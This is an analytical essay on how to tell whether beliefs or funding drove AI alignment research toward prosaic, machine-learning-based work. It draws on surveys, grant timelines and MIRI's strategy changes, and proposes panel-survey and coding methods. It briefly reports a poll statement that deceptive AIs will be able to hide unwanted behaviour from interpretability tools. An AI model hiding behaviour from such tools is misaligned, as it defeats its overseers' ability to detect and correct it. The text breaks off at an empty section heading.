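# Measuring whether beliefs or funding changed first in AI alignment research

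## The turn to prosaic alignment and what each explanation predicts

AI alignment is research on making AI systems pursue what their developers or users intend. For most of the 2010s, a large part of the field consisted of mathematics and philosophy about idealised agents. Between about 2020 and 2023, most of the field moved to studying the kinds of machine-learning systems that companies were already building, and people in the field disagree about why. Some say researchers changed their minds after seeing new evidence about what advanced AI would look like. Others say researchers moved because grants and jobs opened up for this kind of work. Dates matter because the two accounts imply different sequences of events. If researchers changed their minds in 2020 and the grants arrived in 2022, the grants are a poor explanation for the change, unless researchers expected them.

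### Agent foundations and prosaic alignment

Agent foundations is the mathematical and philosophical study of idealised agents, meant to precede the building of advanced AI. It was based at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, which later said it had focused on this work from 2013. The topics in MIRI's *Our new technical research agenda overview* (2014) include decision theory and logical uncertainty, the problem of assigning probabilities to mathematical statements that nobody has yet proved or refuted. MIRI's *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests* starts from the premise that nobody knows much about the design of smarter-than-human systems, so it concentrates on formal work that doesn't depend on the details. MIRI retitled the agenda "agent foundations" in July 2016 to distinguish it from a second agenda,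 on machine learning, that it planned to pursue in parallel.

Prosaic alignment is alignment work that assumes advanced AI will come from roughly today's machine-learning methods. The term goes back to a November 2016 post by Paul Christiano, who later led OpenAI's alignment team. Christiano called artificial general intelligence (AGI) "prosaic" if it can replicate human behaviour without qualitatively new ideas about how intelligence works. He claimed only that the chance of AGI arriving this way was above 10%, but he still thought the case should probably be the largest focus of alignment research. He argued that work could start at once, because the proposals then under discussion depended little on the unknown details of future systems. The work also mattered most if AGI came soon, when there would be the least time for new ideas. Some researchers, especially at MIRI, thought that aligning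 such a system was probably infeasible. Christiano replied that no argument for this was nearly rigorous enough, and that a good one would be valuable because it would change what AI researchers did.

That argument depends on two beliefs. The first is a credence (a degree of belief stated as a probability), *p*, that advanced AI will use today's methods. The second is a tractability belief, *t*, which is how likely a person thinks prosaic work is to make useful progress if pursued, assuming advanced AI does use those methods. As a first approximation, the appeal of prosaic work is *p* × *t*, though this understates it a little because Christiano expected prosaic work to carry over in part to other kinds of AI. Someone who goes from *p* = 10% to *p* = 60% has six times as much reason to do prosaic work, even if *t* hasn't changed and nobody has published a new alignment result. Anyone dating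 "the change in belief" therefore needs to specify which of the two they mean.

In mid-2020 OpenAI released GPT-3, a language model 116 times the size of its predecessor. The writer Gwern judged it qualitatively different because it could pick up tasks from a few examples or an instruction. That December, MIRI's *2020 updates and strategy* (2020) reported that its main research effort since 2017 had largely failed. On 28 October 2021 Asya Bergal of Open Philanthropy, the largest philanthropic funder of alignment research (renamed Coefficient Giving in November 2025), posted *Open Philanthropy 2021 AI Alignment RFP*, a call for projects on deep learning systems. Open Philanthropy's *Funding for AI Alignment Projects Working With Deep Learning Systems* lists an award date of April 2022. That August, OpenAI's *Our approach to alignment research* (2022) described the company's approach as "iterative,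 empirical". OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. By 2025 Open Philanthropy was inviting proposals in 21 areas, many of them involving experiments on language models.

ChatGPT came too late to have started any of this, though it may well have enlarged it.

### Four explanations

An evidence-driven shift is a change in research direction caused by new reasons to think a direction will work. The best case for one starts with the premise of agent foundations, that nobody knew what advanced AI would look like. After GPT-3, many people thought they did know. In *The Scaling Hypothesis*, Gwern described a view that GPT-3 seemed to support, that intelligence is little more than simple neural units and learning algorithms applied to varied experience at enormous scale. If so, GPT-3 was an early example of what alignment researchers had been reasoning about in the abstract, and they could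 experiment on it. *Nobody's on the ball on AGI alignment* adds that nearly all progress in deep learning has come from experiment, often from crude hacks and intuition, so progress in aligning deep learning systems will probably come the same way.

Those arguments mostly raise *p*. Reasons to raise *t* came later, and several appear in *No, alignment isn't solved*, an early 2026 article in Transformer. In 2019 prominent AI researchers were still debating whether an AI could ever learn human values. Adrià Garriga-Alonso, formerly of Redwood Research, told the magazine that models now understand those values "fairly innately" after training on human text. Ryan Greenblatt, Redwood's chief scientist, said that baseline methods of scalable oversight, which use AI to help people supervise systems more capable than themselves, had worked better than he expected. This is decent evidence that people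 changed their minds for reasons, but weaker evidence about the turn, because a belief someone forms while doing the work can't explain why they took it up.

Funding alone does not easily explain MIRI's change of direction. Its executive director, Nate Soares, wrote in December 2020 that neither he nor Eliezer Yudkowsky, MIRI's co-founder, had enough hope in the 2017 project to keep it as their main effort, partly because it was moving too slowly for the time they thought was left. They lost this confidence while MIRI was still well funded. Open Philanthropy had given it $4.38 million that year, and it did not hold a formal winter fundraiser. But MIRI's leaders remained pessimistic about most other proposals too, and they expected their next directions to look unlike the popular ones. Because they lost faith in one agenda without gaining any in its rivals, the case supports perhaps half of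 the evidence-driven explanation.

An incentive-driven shift is a change in research direction caused by the money, jobs or status that come with a direction. In the crude version, researchers pick whatever pays. John Wentworth's *The Field of AI Alignment* (2024) gives a much better version, which doesn't require anyone to be cynical. Wentworth, an alignment researcher, imagines two newcomers on short grants. Alice takes a hard problem, correctly sees after a few months that she is making no progress, and leaves for policy work. Bob takes an easier problem and gets some toy results, so he carries on and funders keep paying him. If this happens across a field, most of the people left in it are working on easy problems, whether or not those problems matter. A similar selection happens inside companies. The head of an AI company who wants to build AGI first and also needs a safety strategy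 will adopt the ideas of whichever safety thinker's views are most compatible with racing ahead.

Wentworth adds a psychological mechanism, in which newcomers glimpse the hard part of a problem, see no way to start on it, and turn back to something easier. On this account, their stated belief is a justification they find after the switch.

Wentworth's post contains no dates or data. Alice and Bob are invented, and Wentworth assumes that most of the field works on the wrong things. One reviewer of the post replied that much of what he complains about is correct prioritisation by tractability, but granted that people at AI companies have incentives to think alignment is easy. Bob's example seems unlikely to settle the disagreement, because his toy results are both what the funder rewards and a reason to think the agenda is making progress. Wentworth allows that, under his model, the easy problems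 could turn out to be the right ones.

These explanations have two rivals, and both complicate the question of which changed first. One is a common cause, a third event that moves both belief and money. GPT-3 is the obvious candidate. Funders could read about it as easily as researchers could, and it gave OpenAI, which sold access to its models, a commercial reason to hire people who could make those models work as intended. The 2021 call seems to reflect its funders' own beliefs. Bergal and her colleague Nick Beckstead set out their views on the risks before describing what Open Philanthropy would pay for, and they limited the call to scenarios in which advanced AI consists of large neural networks. Bad news can also be a common cause, affecting both opinion and employment. A commenter on *The Field of AI Alignment* argued that once MIRI had in effect declared defeat, many people concluded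 that anything resembling agent foundations was doomed. The same change of course at MIRI also moved some of its staff to other work.

The other rival explanation is feedback between beliefs and funding. A few convinced people win the first grants, the grants pay for experiments, and the experiments convince more people, some of whom award grants. Open Philanthropy had something like this in mind when it requested project proposals in 2021. Some of the projects were to measure risk, and it hoped the measurements would help direct later research and supply stronger arguments for worrying. A researcher persuaded by such measurements has responded to evidence that a grant paid for.

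### What to date, and for whom

Belief, research output, money and jobs need separate dates, because none is a reliable proxy for another. Garriga-Alonso, for example, told Transformer that he quit his AI safety job in December 2025 because he thought current strategies would be enough and saw "no point" in more speculative alignment work. Anyone who used his papers to measure his belief would have wrongly inferred that he had lost confidence in those strategies.

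Grant databases are also an incomplete record of alignment jobs, because a company can hire a whole alignment team without a grant. A single grant round also has several dates. Applicants to the 2021 call had until 10 January 2022, Open Philanthropy expected to decide by late March, and the recorded award came in April, about six months after the announcement. Researchers who changed topic because of the call could have done so at any point during those six months.

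Whether beliefs or funding changed first may also depend on whether the evidence concerns one researcher, one agenda (a research programme within alignment, such as interpretability, the study of what happens inside a neural network), or the whole field. A field's average view can change by conversion, when members change their minds, or by turnover, when different people join and leave. Suppose 30 of a field's 100 researchers favour prosaic work, and 200 newcomers arrive, of whom 180 favour it. The share rises from 30% to 70% without anyone changing their mind. Surveys of the whole field before and after would detect this shift, but interviews with the original 100 would not.

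The table shows the order each explanation predicts for each unit. Incentives have two rows because researchers who follow money and funders who select researchers produce different evidence.

| Explanation | One researcher | One agenda | Whole field |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evidence-driven | New evidence, then belief, then change of topic, then grant or job | Belief rises, then papers, then money and jobs | Average belief moves before money; long-standing members change their minds |
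| Incentive-driven: researchers follow money | Grant or job offer, then change of topic, then belief, if it changes at all | Money and jobs, then papers, then belief | Money moves first; long-standing members change their minds late |
| Incentive-driven: funders and employers select | No change of mind; the researcher stays or leaves depending on support | Money and jobs, then a change in who works on it, then papers | Money, then membership, then average belief; long-standing members hold their old views |
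| Common cause | The event, then belief and offers, in either order | The event, then belief and money, in either order | Both move after the event; the gap between them shows only which reacts faster |
| Feedback | Belief, then grant, then results, then stronger belief (or grant first) | Belief and money take turns | Each moves first in some periods; the apparent starter depends on where the data begin |

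### Where the predictions coincide

The explanations are hardest to tell apart when the same evidence persuades both funders and researchers. Suppose a grantmaker studies GPT-3, changes her mind within weeks and opens a call for proposals, while researchers who are just as impressed spend a year finishing their current projects. Funding then changes before papers do, as the incentive-driven explanation predicts, even though everyone responded to evidence. Distinguishing this case from one in which researchers followed the money would require a record of what they believed, written before the call opened.

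Different explanations can also be true of different people. Evidence may have persuaded the funders, whose money then redirected researchers who had not changed their minds. In that case, belief changed before funding if we measure the funders' beliefs, but not if we measure the researchers'.

Average opinion is a poor guide to what caused the turn, since persuasion and selection would both shift it in the same direction. A better test is whether researchers who were in the field before 2020 and still there in 2023 changed their minds. If evidence drove the turn, many of them should have, including people whose funding never depended on their topic. If selection drove it, most should hold the same views as before. Cases where beliefs and funding favored different work are also informative despite being few, which is why MIRI in 2020 comes up repeatedly. Even a clear order of events can mislead,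 for instance when researchers shift early because they expect grants.

### Fixing the predictions and the definition first

Two definitions of "prosaic", three units of analysis and two dates for each grant (announcement and award) give twelve ways to compare belief with money, even before anyone decides how large a rise counts as a change. With this many comparisons, an analyst who looks long enough can find almost any order. If the analyst sees all twelve results and then picks which to report, a finding that belief came first means very little. The analyst can avoid this problem by writing down beforehand which comparison is the main one and which result would count against each explanation.

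Leaving the turn loosely defined would cause the most error. By Christiano's test, which concerns what a researcher assumes about future AI, the turn has roots well before GPT-3, so GPT-3 could have sped it up but not started it. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) listed five practical research problems about accidents in machine learning systems. Taylor and colleagues (2016) wrote MIRI's own machine-learning agenda, which asked for solutions that would still apply to systems far more capable than any that existed.

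If we instead define prosaic work by method, as experiments on large language models, almost all of it will fall after 2020, because there was little to experiment on earlier. This definition guarantees that the turn comes after the release of GPT-3, so that order would appear to support the evidence-driven explanation even if the explanation were false.

Some research changes category depending on which definition is used. *Nobody's on the ball on AGI alignment* describes Christiano's later research, on what he calls heuristic arguments, as "galaxy-brained math proofs". That research counts as prosaic if the term means assuming today's methods, but not if it means experimental. MIRI's project of 2017 to 2020 fits neither category. MIRI calls it "engineering-heavy", yet Soares described it as a search for foundations that did not rely on gradient descent, the standard procedure for training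 neural networks. A scheme with only two categories would have to put the project in one of them and count its end as a loss for that category.

"Today's methods" also has to be tied to a year. A technique that was new in 2020 may be routine by 2025, so if the definition moves with the calendar, work on that technique becomes prosaic even though nobody has changed direction. A sensible scheme would fix the reference year at 2020, keep a third category for work like MIRI's, and label every paper and grant twice, once for what it assumes about future AI and once for whether it experiments on existing models. If beliefs change before funding under one label but after it under the other, the order depends on the labelling.

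## Measuring belief with surveys of researchers

To learn whether long-standing researchers changed their minds, someone would have had to ask the same people about research agendas before 2020 and again afterwards. Nobody seems to have done this. Before ChatGPT, survey organisers mostly asked how dangerous AI was. Questions about agendas start in 2023, when much of the turn was over, and each organiser has since asked different people different questions.

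### Before ChatGPT

Rob Bensinger's *“Existential risk from AI” survey results* (2021) reports answers to two questions that he sent to about 117 people in May 2021, while working at MIRI. He wrote directly to MIRI's research team and to people who had recently left OpenAI. Contacts at OpenAI, DeepMind, Open Philanthropy and two university research groups forwarded the survey to their colleagues. The first question asked how likely it was that the future would be drastically less valuable than it could have been because humanity had not done enough technical safety research. The second asked how likely the same outcome was because AI systems had not done what the people deploying them intended. The median answers among the 44 people who replied were 20% and 30%, respectively.

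Those numbers don't measure which agenda respondents favoured, since a person who answered 30% could have favoured agent foundations, prosaic alignment or neither. They also depended heavily on how people read the questions. One respondent answered 50% to the second question but added that on a narrower reading the answer would be more like 15%.

Nine months earlier, another group had asked 75 AI safety and governance researchers for the probability of an existential catastrophe due to AI, meaning extinction or a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's potential. The median was 10%. The organisers didn't believe that the field's estimate had doubled or tripled in the year after GPT-3, as the two surveys would suggest if plotted as a series. In the comments on *Existential risk from AI survey results*, one of the 2020 survey's organisers pointed out that its question was broader and so should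 have drawn higher answers. This organiser attributed the difference to the wording, chance and the mix of respondents. MIRI staff, whose median on Bensinger's second question was 70%, made up 5 of the 27 people who gave him an affiliation, compared with 1 of 43 in 2020.

The MIRI explanation accounts for little of the difference, because leaving out MIRI staff and everyone without a stated affiliation lowers Bensinger's median only from 30% to 26%. Bensinger pointed to the answer format of the 2020 survey, in which people picked from a list with fourteen options below 10% and two above 90%. Such a list can make a low answer seem normal. He also thought the 2020 sample contained fewer AI researchers. Nobody can now tell how much each of these mattered.

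In 2017, Bensinger guessed that at least 80% of the safety researchers at five organisations would give a probability above 10% in answer to a question close to the first one in his survey. In 2021, 11 of 19 (58%) did. He suspected that the field had shifted since 2017, but conceded that his guess might have been wrong at the time. Without a survey from 2017, he couldn't distinguish between these explanations.

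Other surveys came close to the right date or the right subject. *Results from a survey on tool use and workflows in alignment* reports on a March 2022 questionnaire for alignment researchers, but it covered their software and working habits. Rethink Priorities' *Survey on intermediate goals in AI governance* is more relevant. In October and November 2022, its organisers asked 229 people how they would feel about funding for each of 53 goals, and 107 replied. In the discussion of the survey's Alignment Forum post, one of the organisers called it unfortunate that they had run it before ChatGPT. But that timing is useful for dating changes in belief, because it provides a baseline from the last weeks before the release. However, all 53 goals are in AI governance.

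The closest thing to a record from before ChatGPT of what researchers believed about a particular alignment agenda comes from a funder, Open Philanthropy. In 2016 it had four technical advisers, including Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei, assess MIRI's recent results in agent foundations. Eight outside academics reviewed some of the papers for technical progress. The advisers generally did not think that solving MIRI's problems would be crucial to reducing risk. They strongly agreed that the work was especially unlikely to help if deep learning produced transformative AI within 20 years. Open Philanthropy then gave MIRI $500,000, after considering a grant of $1.5 million a year for two years.

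This shows that one funder had doubts about agent foundations four years before GPT-3, but it is much weaker evidence about the field. The funder chose the advisers, and Christiano, who had thought about the subject longest, was the most optimistic of them about MIRI's work. MIRI had predicted that the reviewers would probably be unimpressed whether or not it had made progress, because they had too little time for discussion.

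### Asking about agendas

For *Big Picture AI Safety*, McLean (2024) interviewed 17 AI safety experts between March 2023 and February 2024 and asked which research direction would reduce existential risk the most. Interpretability, evaluations (tests of what models can and will do) and governance research came up most often. When McLean asked about the field's mistakes, a common answer was that it had relied too much on theoretical argument. No one from MIRI was available for an interview, so the people many interviewees criticised did not get to reply.

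McLean also collected something close to *p*, the credence that advanced AI will use today's methods. Seven interviewees expected the first human-level AI to resemble current language models, with some changes, and four expected something quite different. Two of the seven said researchers should concentrate on current systems, however likely human-level AI is to resemble them, because those are the systems they can study. A survey that measured only *p* would miss this reason for doing prosaic work.

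AE Studio's *Key takeaways from our EA and alignment research surveys* (2024) reports the first sizeable survey to ask alignment researchers about a full list of agendas. About 125 alignment researchers rated how promising they found each direction. They rated evaluations and interpretability highest, followed by other prosaic approaches, plans to have AI systems solve alignment, and finally theoretical work. Respondents also predicted their colleagues' ranking well. AE Studio suspects that the favoured agendas offer quick, measurable and prestigious progress. That would fit a shift driven by incentives, but AE Studio did not test this explanation, and it has a stake in the matter because it pursues neglected approaches that it would itself classify as theory.

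Recruitment is the bigger problem for a study of belief and money. AE Studio posted an open link on two forums and offered to donate $40 for each eligible respondent. Alignment researchers were eligible only if they had current grant funding, so those whose agendas had already lost funding had less reason to answer. Only about 40% of the sample had been involved in alignment for two years or more. Most of the others would have arrived in 2022 or later, too late to have changed their minds during the turn.

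There is some evidence that open survey links can distort a ranking. AE Studio ran a parallel survey of people in effective altruism, a movement that tries to find the most effective ways of doing good, and they rated global health and animal welfare above AI risk. A commenter on *Key takeaways from our EA and alignment research surveys* cited a much larger survey of the movement. In that survey, more than 500 people working at the movement's organisations, and 800 doing direct work on its causes, ranked AI risk and biosecurity highest. No larger survey of alignment researchers exists to check AE Studio's results for that group.

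O'Brien, Dolan and colleagues (2025) used much more precise wording in *Expert Survey*. They invited 515 researchers, mainly people who had written key publications, and 53 replied between December 2024 and March 2025. For each of 105 research areas, respondents could say how far they agreed with two statements. The first was that solving the area's core problems would significantly reduce the risk of AI causing more than 100 deaths or $10 billion in damage. The second was that an extra $10 million over two years would bring "significant, measurable advancements".

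Evaluation and monitoring took most of the top places. The results further down don't fit the idea that specialists had abandoned agent foundations. Embedded agency, the study of agents that are part of the world they reason about, scored 3.55 out of 5 for importance and 3.09 for tractability. Feature and circuit analysis, a central part of interpretability, scored 3.43 and 3.17. Reinforcement learning from AI feedback, a prosaic technique, scored lower than both, at 3.10 and 2.80.

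These scores are weak evidence, though. Respondents first picked the categories they had expertise in, so different people rated embedded agency and circuit analysis, and both groups probably viewed the work they rated more favourably than average. Replies were anonymous, and O'Brien and colleagues could not check whether respondents favoured their own work. The samples were also tiny. Only six people rated the tractability of circuit analysis, and they disagreed so much that, even if they were a random sample, the 95% margin of error would be about ±1.5 points on a five-point scale. The score could drop from 3.2 to 2.2 in a repeat survey even if nobody had changed their mind.

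### Two polls from 2026

In February 2026 the organisers of the Summit on Existential Security, a small meeting for leaders in work on existential risk, surveyed its expected attendees. Fifty-nine agreed to have their answers published. Their median estimate of the probability of human extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100 was 25%. The organisers also asked whether the community should direct more or fewer resources to each type of risk, on the current margin. Forty-three of the 59 wanted more for scenarios in which people use AI to seize power. The average answer for takeover by misaligned AI leaned slightly towards fewer resources, almost entirely because of respondents who expected AGI after 2032. Only 15% included technical AI safety research when asked to choose up to three fields that most needed significant extra resources.

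A critic objected in the comments that the organisers had polled people who largely shared one outlook, after giving them a reading list in which prominent members of the same group argued for more work on AI-enabled power grabs, and had then presented the results as what leaders in the field believe. The critic guessed that this group represented about 30% of thinking on the subject. An organiser accepted that attendees were selected for concern about existential risk, but thought the reading had mattered less than the critic supposed. Attendees' votes had soon replaced the organisers' choice of what to read first, and many people had probably answered before opening any of the reading, though the organiser did not have full data on this. Organisers could easily check next time by recording when each person answered and when they first opened the reading.

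Even if the reading had no effect, the results still depend on who was invited. Another commenter listed five groups with distinct outlooks, including MIRI and academic machine learning, that the meeting might have underrepresented. An attendee judged that about half of them were decently represented. If the next summit invites more people from MIRI, the averages could change a lot even if nobody changes their mind.

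In 2026, Compassion Aligned Machine Learning (CaML), a group that wants AI systems to have compassion for all sentient beings, privately polled 14 researchers on 14 statements. It then opened the poll, with one statement added, on the Effective Altruism Forum, where it drew 1,444 votes. One statement relevant to a prosaic agenda was that deceptive AIs will be able to hide unwanted behaviour from interpretability tools. The panel was close to evenly split on this, while 84% of forum voters agreed. The panel leaned towards the view that work to prevent vast suffering matters more at the margin than work on existential risk, while the forum leaned against it. CaML acknowledges that its panel probably cares more than most alignment researchers about suffering and non-human welfare.

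A commenter on CaML's post announcing the polls complained that the statements were too vague to answer. For "Benchmarks will become useless", the commenter wanted to know how many benchmarks, by when, and how useless. They said these details could move an answer from strong disagreement to strong agreement, and suggested making each statement precise enough for a forecasting site to publish. CaML conceded the point but worried that more precise questions would put people off. Another voter reported changing an answer "quite a lot" after learning what a question meant.

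CaML told voters to treat percentage agreement as their credence in the statement, but the scale ran from strong disagreement to strong agreement. This made votes in the middle hard to interpret, because they could come from someone who had studied the matter and settled on 50% or from someone with no idea.

### Why the results do not form a series

| Survey | Who answered | What they judged | Form of answer |
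|---|---|---|---|
| August 2020 | 75 safety and governance researchers | Risk of existential catastrophe from AI | Fixed list of probabilities |
| Bensinger, May 2021 | 44 people working on long-term AI risk | Risk from too little safety research; risk from AI not doing what deployers intended | Any probability |
| McLean, March 2023 to February 2024 | 17 interviewees, none from MIRI | Which research direction reduces risk most | Conversation |
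| AE Studio, 2024 | About 125 alignment researchers, through an open link | How promising each direction is | Five points, from very unpromising to very promising |
| O'Brien and colleagues, December 2024 to March 2025 | 53 specialists, each rating areas they knew | Importance; effect of an extra $10 million | Five points, from disagree to agree |
| Summit, February 2026 | 59 invited leaders | Whether each risk should get more or fewer resources | Five points, from much less to much more |
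| CaML, 2026 | 14 panellists, then forum voters | Agreement with statements about AI | Eleven points, from disagree to agree |

No two rows match in all three of the last columns. Surveys of general machine-learning researchers show more clearly how much this matters, because their organisers have repeated questions. In AI Impacts' *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI*, the median respondent gave a 5% chance that the long-run effect of advanced AI would be extremely bad, the same as in 2016. Zhang, Dreksler and colleagues (2022), in *Forecasting AI Progress*, asked a similar but not identical question in 2019 and got 2%. The answers therefore differed more with a reworded question and a new sample than they did over six years that included the release of GPT-3.

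Different ways of combining individual forecasts can also create an apparent trend. From the same 2016 answers, AI Impacts calculated a 50% chance of human-level AI by 2061, while Zhang and colleagues got 2058. That three-year gap is larger than the change either group reported over time. AI Impacts found that the date had moved two years earlier by 2022, and Zhang and colleagues found that it had moved two years later by 2019.

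Another difficulty is that the alignment surveys measure four separate judgements. Calling an agenda promising is a loose overall verdict that can mix importance, tractability and taste. Calling it tractable, as O'Brien and colleagues used the word, means a particular sum would soon buy visible progress. Saying it deserves more money compares what it should get with what it already gets. Expecting it to solve alignment is a much stronger claim than the other three. Most of AE Studio's respondents found some agendas promising but doubted that current research was on track to solve alignment before AGI.

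A researcher could, without contradiction, think interpretability is very promising, doubt that another $10 million would add much to what companies already spend on it, want the next grant to go to policy work, and expect the field to fail. If someone asked this researcher in 2021 how promising interpretability was, and in 2026 where the next grant should go, their enthusiasm for interpretability would appear to have collapsed even if their views hadn't changed.

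Two of these measures also react to funding directly. As an agenda receives more money, the case for giving it more gets weaker, and an extra $10 million probably buys less. Ratings could therefore fall after funding rises, even among people whose view of the agenda hasn't changed. This is a serious flaw in a study of whether belief or funding changed first, because the ratings partly reflect how much funding an agenda already has. The summit question was also ambiguous. As its critic noted, some people may have asked for more of everything, while others may have assumed a fixed budget and had to rate some agendas lower.

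### Conversion and turnover

Even if every survey asked identical questions, the results could change because different people answered. In a hypothetical field, 40 of 100 researchers favour prosaic work in 2021. By 2025, 20 have left and 220 have arrived. Of the 80 who stayed, 45% favour prosaic work, as do 80% of the newcomers. That makes 36 + 176 = 212 supporters among 300 researchers, so support has risen from 40% to 71%.

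How much of the rise comes from people changing their minds depends on what the 80 thought in 2021. Write *a* for their support in 2021, *c* for their support in 2025, *n* for the newcomers' support, *A* for the average in 2021, and *s* for the share of the 2025 field that was already there in 2021. The change in the average is then

*s*(*c* − *a*) + (1 − *s*)(*n* − *A*) + *s*(*a* − *A*)

where the first term is conversion, the second is the effect of arrivals and the third is the effect of departures. Here *s* is 80/300. If the people who left were typical, *a* was 40%, and conversion contributes 1.3 percentage points of a rise of 30.7. Arrivals contribute the other 29.3.

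But the people who left may not have been typical. If all 20 opposed prosaic work, then 40 of the remaining 80 supported it in 2021, and their support has fallen from 50% to 45%. If all 20 supported it, support among the rest has risen from 25% to 45%. The two surveys look the same in all of these cases, so an analyst can't tell which direction the people who stayed moved without their earlier answers. Net figures also don't show how many people changed their minds. A gain of four supporters could mean that four people converted, or that 14 converted and 10 went the other way.

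Turnover doesn't prove that incentives drove the turn toward prosaic work. One student might have read about GPT-3, concluded that alignment could now be studied experimentally, and only then joined the field because of that evidence. Another might have had no view either way and taken the only funded place on offer. A survey of the field's members would record both as newcomers who favour prosaic work. To tell them apart, a surveyor would need to question people before they enter, for example by surveying everyone who applies to a training programme, including those it turns down.

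### What a repeated panel would need

A panel survey questions the same people more than once. Zhang and colleagues ran one with machine-learning researchers. In 2019 they recontacted all 352 people who had answered the 2016 survey. Eighty-four replied, and Zhang's team could match 49 of them to usable earlier answers. Those 49 had moved their date for a 50% chance of human-level AI from 2062 to 2076, while the average across the two full samples had barely changed. The full samples alone would have suggested that opinion was stable. However, the panel was so small that the 14-year shift was not statistically significant.

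The people who dropped out were also more likely to have taken their first degree in Asia (29%, against 14% of those who stayed). In the main 2019 sample, people with Asian degrees expected human-level AI much sooner than people with North American degrees. A regression on all the demographic variables together found no significant difference between those who dropped out and those who stayed, so the gap may be due to chance. Dropout is a greater risk in surveys of alignment researchers, because people who lose their funding may leave the field and stop answering, and the incentive-driven explanation is about those people.

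A panel for alignment should therefore start from a list of everyone who published alignment research, or held a grant or job in it, in a given year. It should keep following those who leave and add newcomers at every wave. Questions along these lines would keep the different judgements apart:

- What is the probability that the first AI able to do 90% of the computer-based jobs of 2020 will get most of its ability from training neural networks by gradient descent?
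- Suppose 100 researchers work full-time on this agenda for three years. What is the probability that most of a group of reviewers, named today, will judge that AI developers can use the results to prevent a failure they could not prevent before? What if the researchers have 15 years?
- How would you divide a fixed $10 million among these agendas next year?
- What is the probability that you could get funding for each agenda next year?

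Researchers answer the first two questions with probabilities, *p* and *t*. The second question specifies the amount of effort so that the answer doesn't depend on current budgets. It uses the longer horizon because O'Brien and colleagues found that a two-year limit disadvantages slow research. The last question is meant to identify researchers who change direction because they expect grants that haven't been announced yet.

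The wording of the questions must stay the same in every wave. Zhang and colleagues found that people gave timelines 57% shorter when asked for the year by which an event would reach a given probability than when asked for its probability by a given year. If a question has to change, half the panel should get the old version and half the new one for at least one wave, so that the effect of the wording can be measured and removed.

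Survey waves should run on fixed dates, about every three months, because an annual survey could easily miss whether opinions moved before a funding call, during it or after the money arrived. Open Philanthropy's 2021 call took roughly six months from announcement to award. Each wave should record the respondent's employer, current funder, the date their funding ends and any applications in progress. With these details, the survey couldn't be simply anonymous, as most earlier ones were, and people may adjust their answers if they think a funder could see them. One participant in the 2020 survey recalled, in the comments on *Existential risk from AI survey results*, feeling uneasy about giving a 65% probability to something that reputable colleagues might put at 10%, despite believing the survey was anonymous. A third party with no grants to give should hold the names and release only coded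 data.

A panel can be a manageable size if people keep answering. Suppose 15% of a panel switches to prosaic work over some period and 5% switches away from it. The panel needs about 150 people who answer both times to have an 80% chance of detecting this net shift of 10 points at the usual 5% significance level. Two separate random samples would need about 385 people each to detect a rise from 40% to 50%. But if the panel retained people at the rate Zhang and colleagues did, the first wave would have to include nearly 1,100 people to end up with 150. Paying respondents would probably help more than inviting extra ones.

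### Why recall is a weak substitute

A panel that starts now can't measure what people believed in 2019, but researchers can be asked to recall their earlier views. In the August 2020 survey, 69% of respondents said they had lowered their probability for the classic scenario of a single hostile superintelligence since their first year in the field. This hints that some researchers did change their minds before the turn was far along. But the respondents had started in different years, so their answers don't show when the change happened, and no one had recorded their first-year estimates to check their recollections against. The survey also couldn't reach people who had already left the field.

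People also tend to remember their old opinions as closer to their current ones than they were. This makes changes of mind look smaller and, more importantly here, earlier. A researcher who took a grant for interpretability in 2022 and came to believe in the agenda in 2023 may sincerely recall having been convinced since 2021. Because the dates in grant records don't shift in this way, comparing them with researchers' memories would tend to show belief changing before funding even when the funding came first. Interviewers who have to rely on memory can limit the problem by asking for an email, grant application or forum post from the time and using it to date the belief.

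## Dating changes of mind from published statements

Forum posts, papers, talks and strategy updates are dated, unlike memories, which tend to place changes of belief too early. But people seldom publish a change of mind on the day it happens, so the first published statement of a new view usually comes after the change. An analyst who uses that statement's date as the date of the change will too often conclude that funding changed first.

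### From statements to intervals

It is safer to date each change to the interval between the last statement of the old view and the first statement of the new one. Suppose a researcher calls interpretability promising in March 2021 and a dead end in February 2022. A grant for other work awarded in January 2021 came before the change, and one awarded in June 2022 came after it. If the grant was awarded in September 2021, the statements don't show which came first, and dating the change to the interval's midpoint would hide that uncertainty.

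The analyst should choose whom to study before looking at what they believe, and can use the same list that a panel survey would start from. Searching for people who say they changed their minds would leave out those who didn't change them.

For each person, the analyst collects every dated statement about the agenda and records the person's employer and main funder on that date. The date should be the day the person wrote or spoke. McLean took one to four months to write up most of the interviews for *Big Picture AI Safety*, and a year for one of them, and warned that opinions might have changed in the meantime.

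Two readers then code the statements separately, using a written codebook that says what counts as what. Each entry covers one person's view of one agenda on one date, and needs at least these fields:

- Tractability: favourable, mixed, unfavourable or no view. Working on an agenda doesn't count as a favourable view of it.
- Overall risk: any estimate of how likely AI is to cause a catastrophe, kept apart from tractability.
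- Reasons: what the person says changed their mind, and when any evidence they cite came out.
- Purpose: whether the statement announces a decision, asks for money or recruits staff.

Raw agreement between the readers flatters them, because two people who code nearly everything as favourable will agree most of the time whatever they read. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

*κ* = (*O* − *E*) / (1 − *E*)

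*O* is the share of statements on which the readers agree, and *E* is the share on which they would agree by chance, given how often each reader uses each code. Suppose they agree on 170 of 200 statements, so *O* is 0.85. One reader codes 70% as favourable, 20% as mixed and 10% as unfavourable, and the other codes 65%, 20% and 15%. Then *E* = 0.7 × 0.65 + 0.2 × 0.2 + 0.1 × 0.15 = 0.51, and *κ* = 0.34 / 0.49, or about 0.69. Many researchers would want a value nearer 0.8 before relying on the codes.

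Two readers can have a high kappa and still disagree about when a person changed their mind, because only the statements on either side of a change determine its date. They could agree on 19 of the person's 20 statements and still date the change a year apart. They should report kappa along with how often they place the change between the same two statements.

A language model can apply the codebook to thousands of statements, provided someone first checks its codes against a hand-coded sample. Both the human coders and the model should receive the passages in random order, with names and dates removed. Otherwise, a coder who knows that MIRI gave up on a project in 2020 will read doubts into what it wrote in 2019. Removing names and dates may not be enough if the model's training data included the same posts. To test for this, researchers can attach false dates to the passages. If the codes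 change with the false dates, the model is coding from what it learned about the period in training and not from the passage.

Even a low error rate in coding statements can also create false changes of mind. If a coder gets 5% of statements wrong at random, someone who made 20 statements and never changed their mind has a 64% chance of appearing to change it at least once. Requiring two consecutive statements of the new view cuts that chance to under 5%, but it excludes people who announced a change once and didn't return to the subject.

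### MIRI from 2017 to 2024

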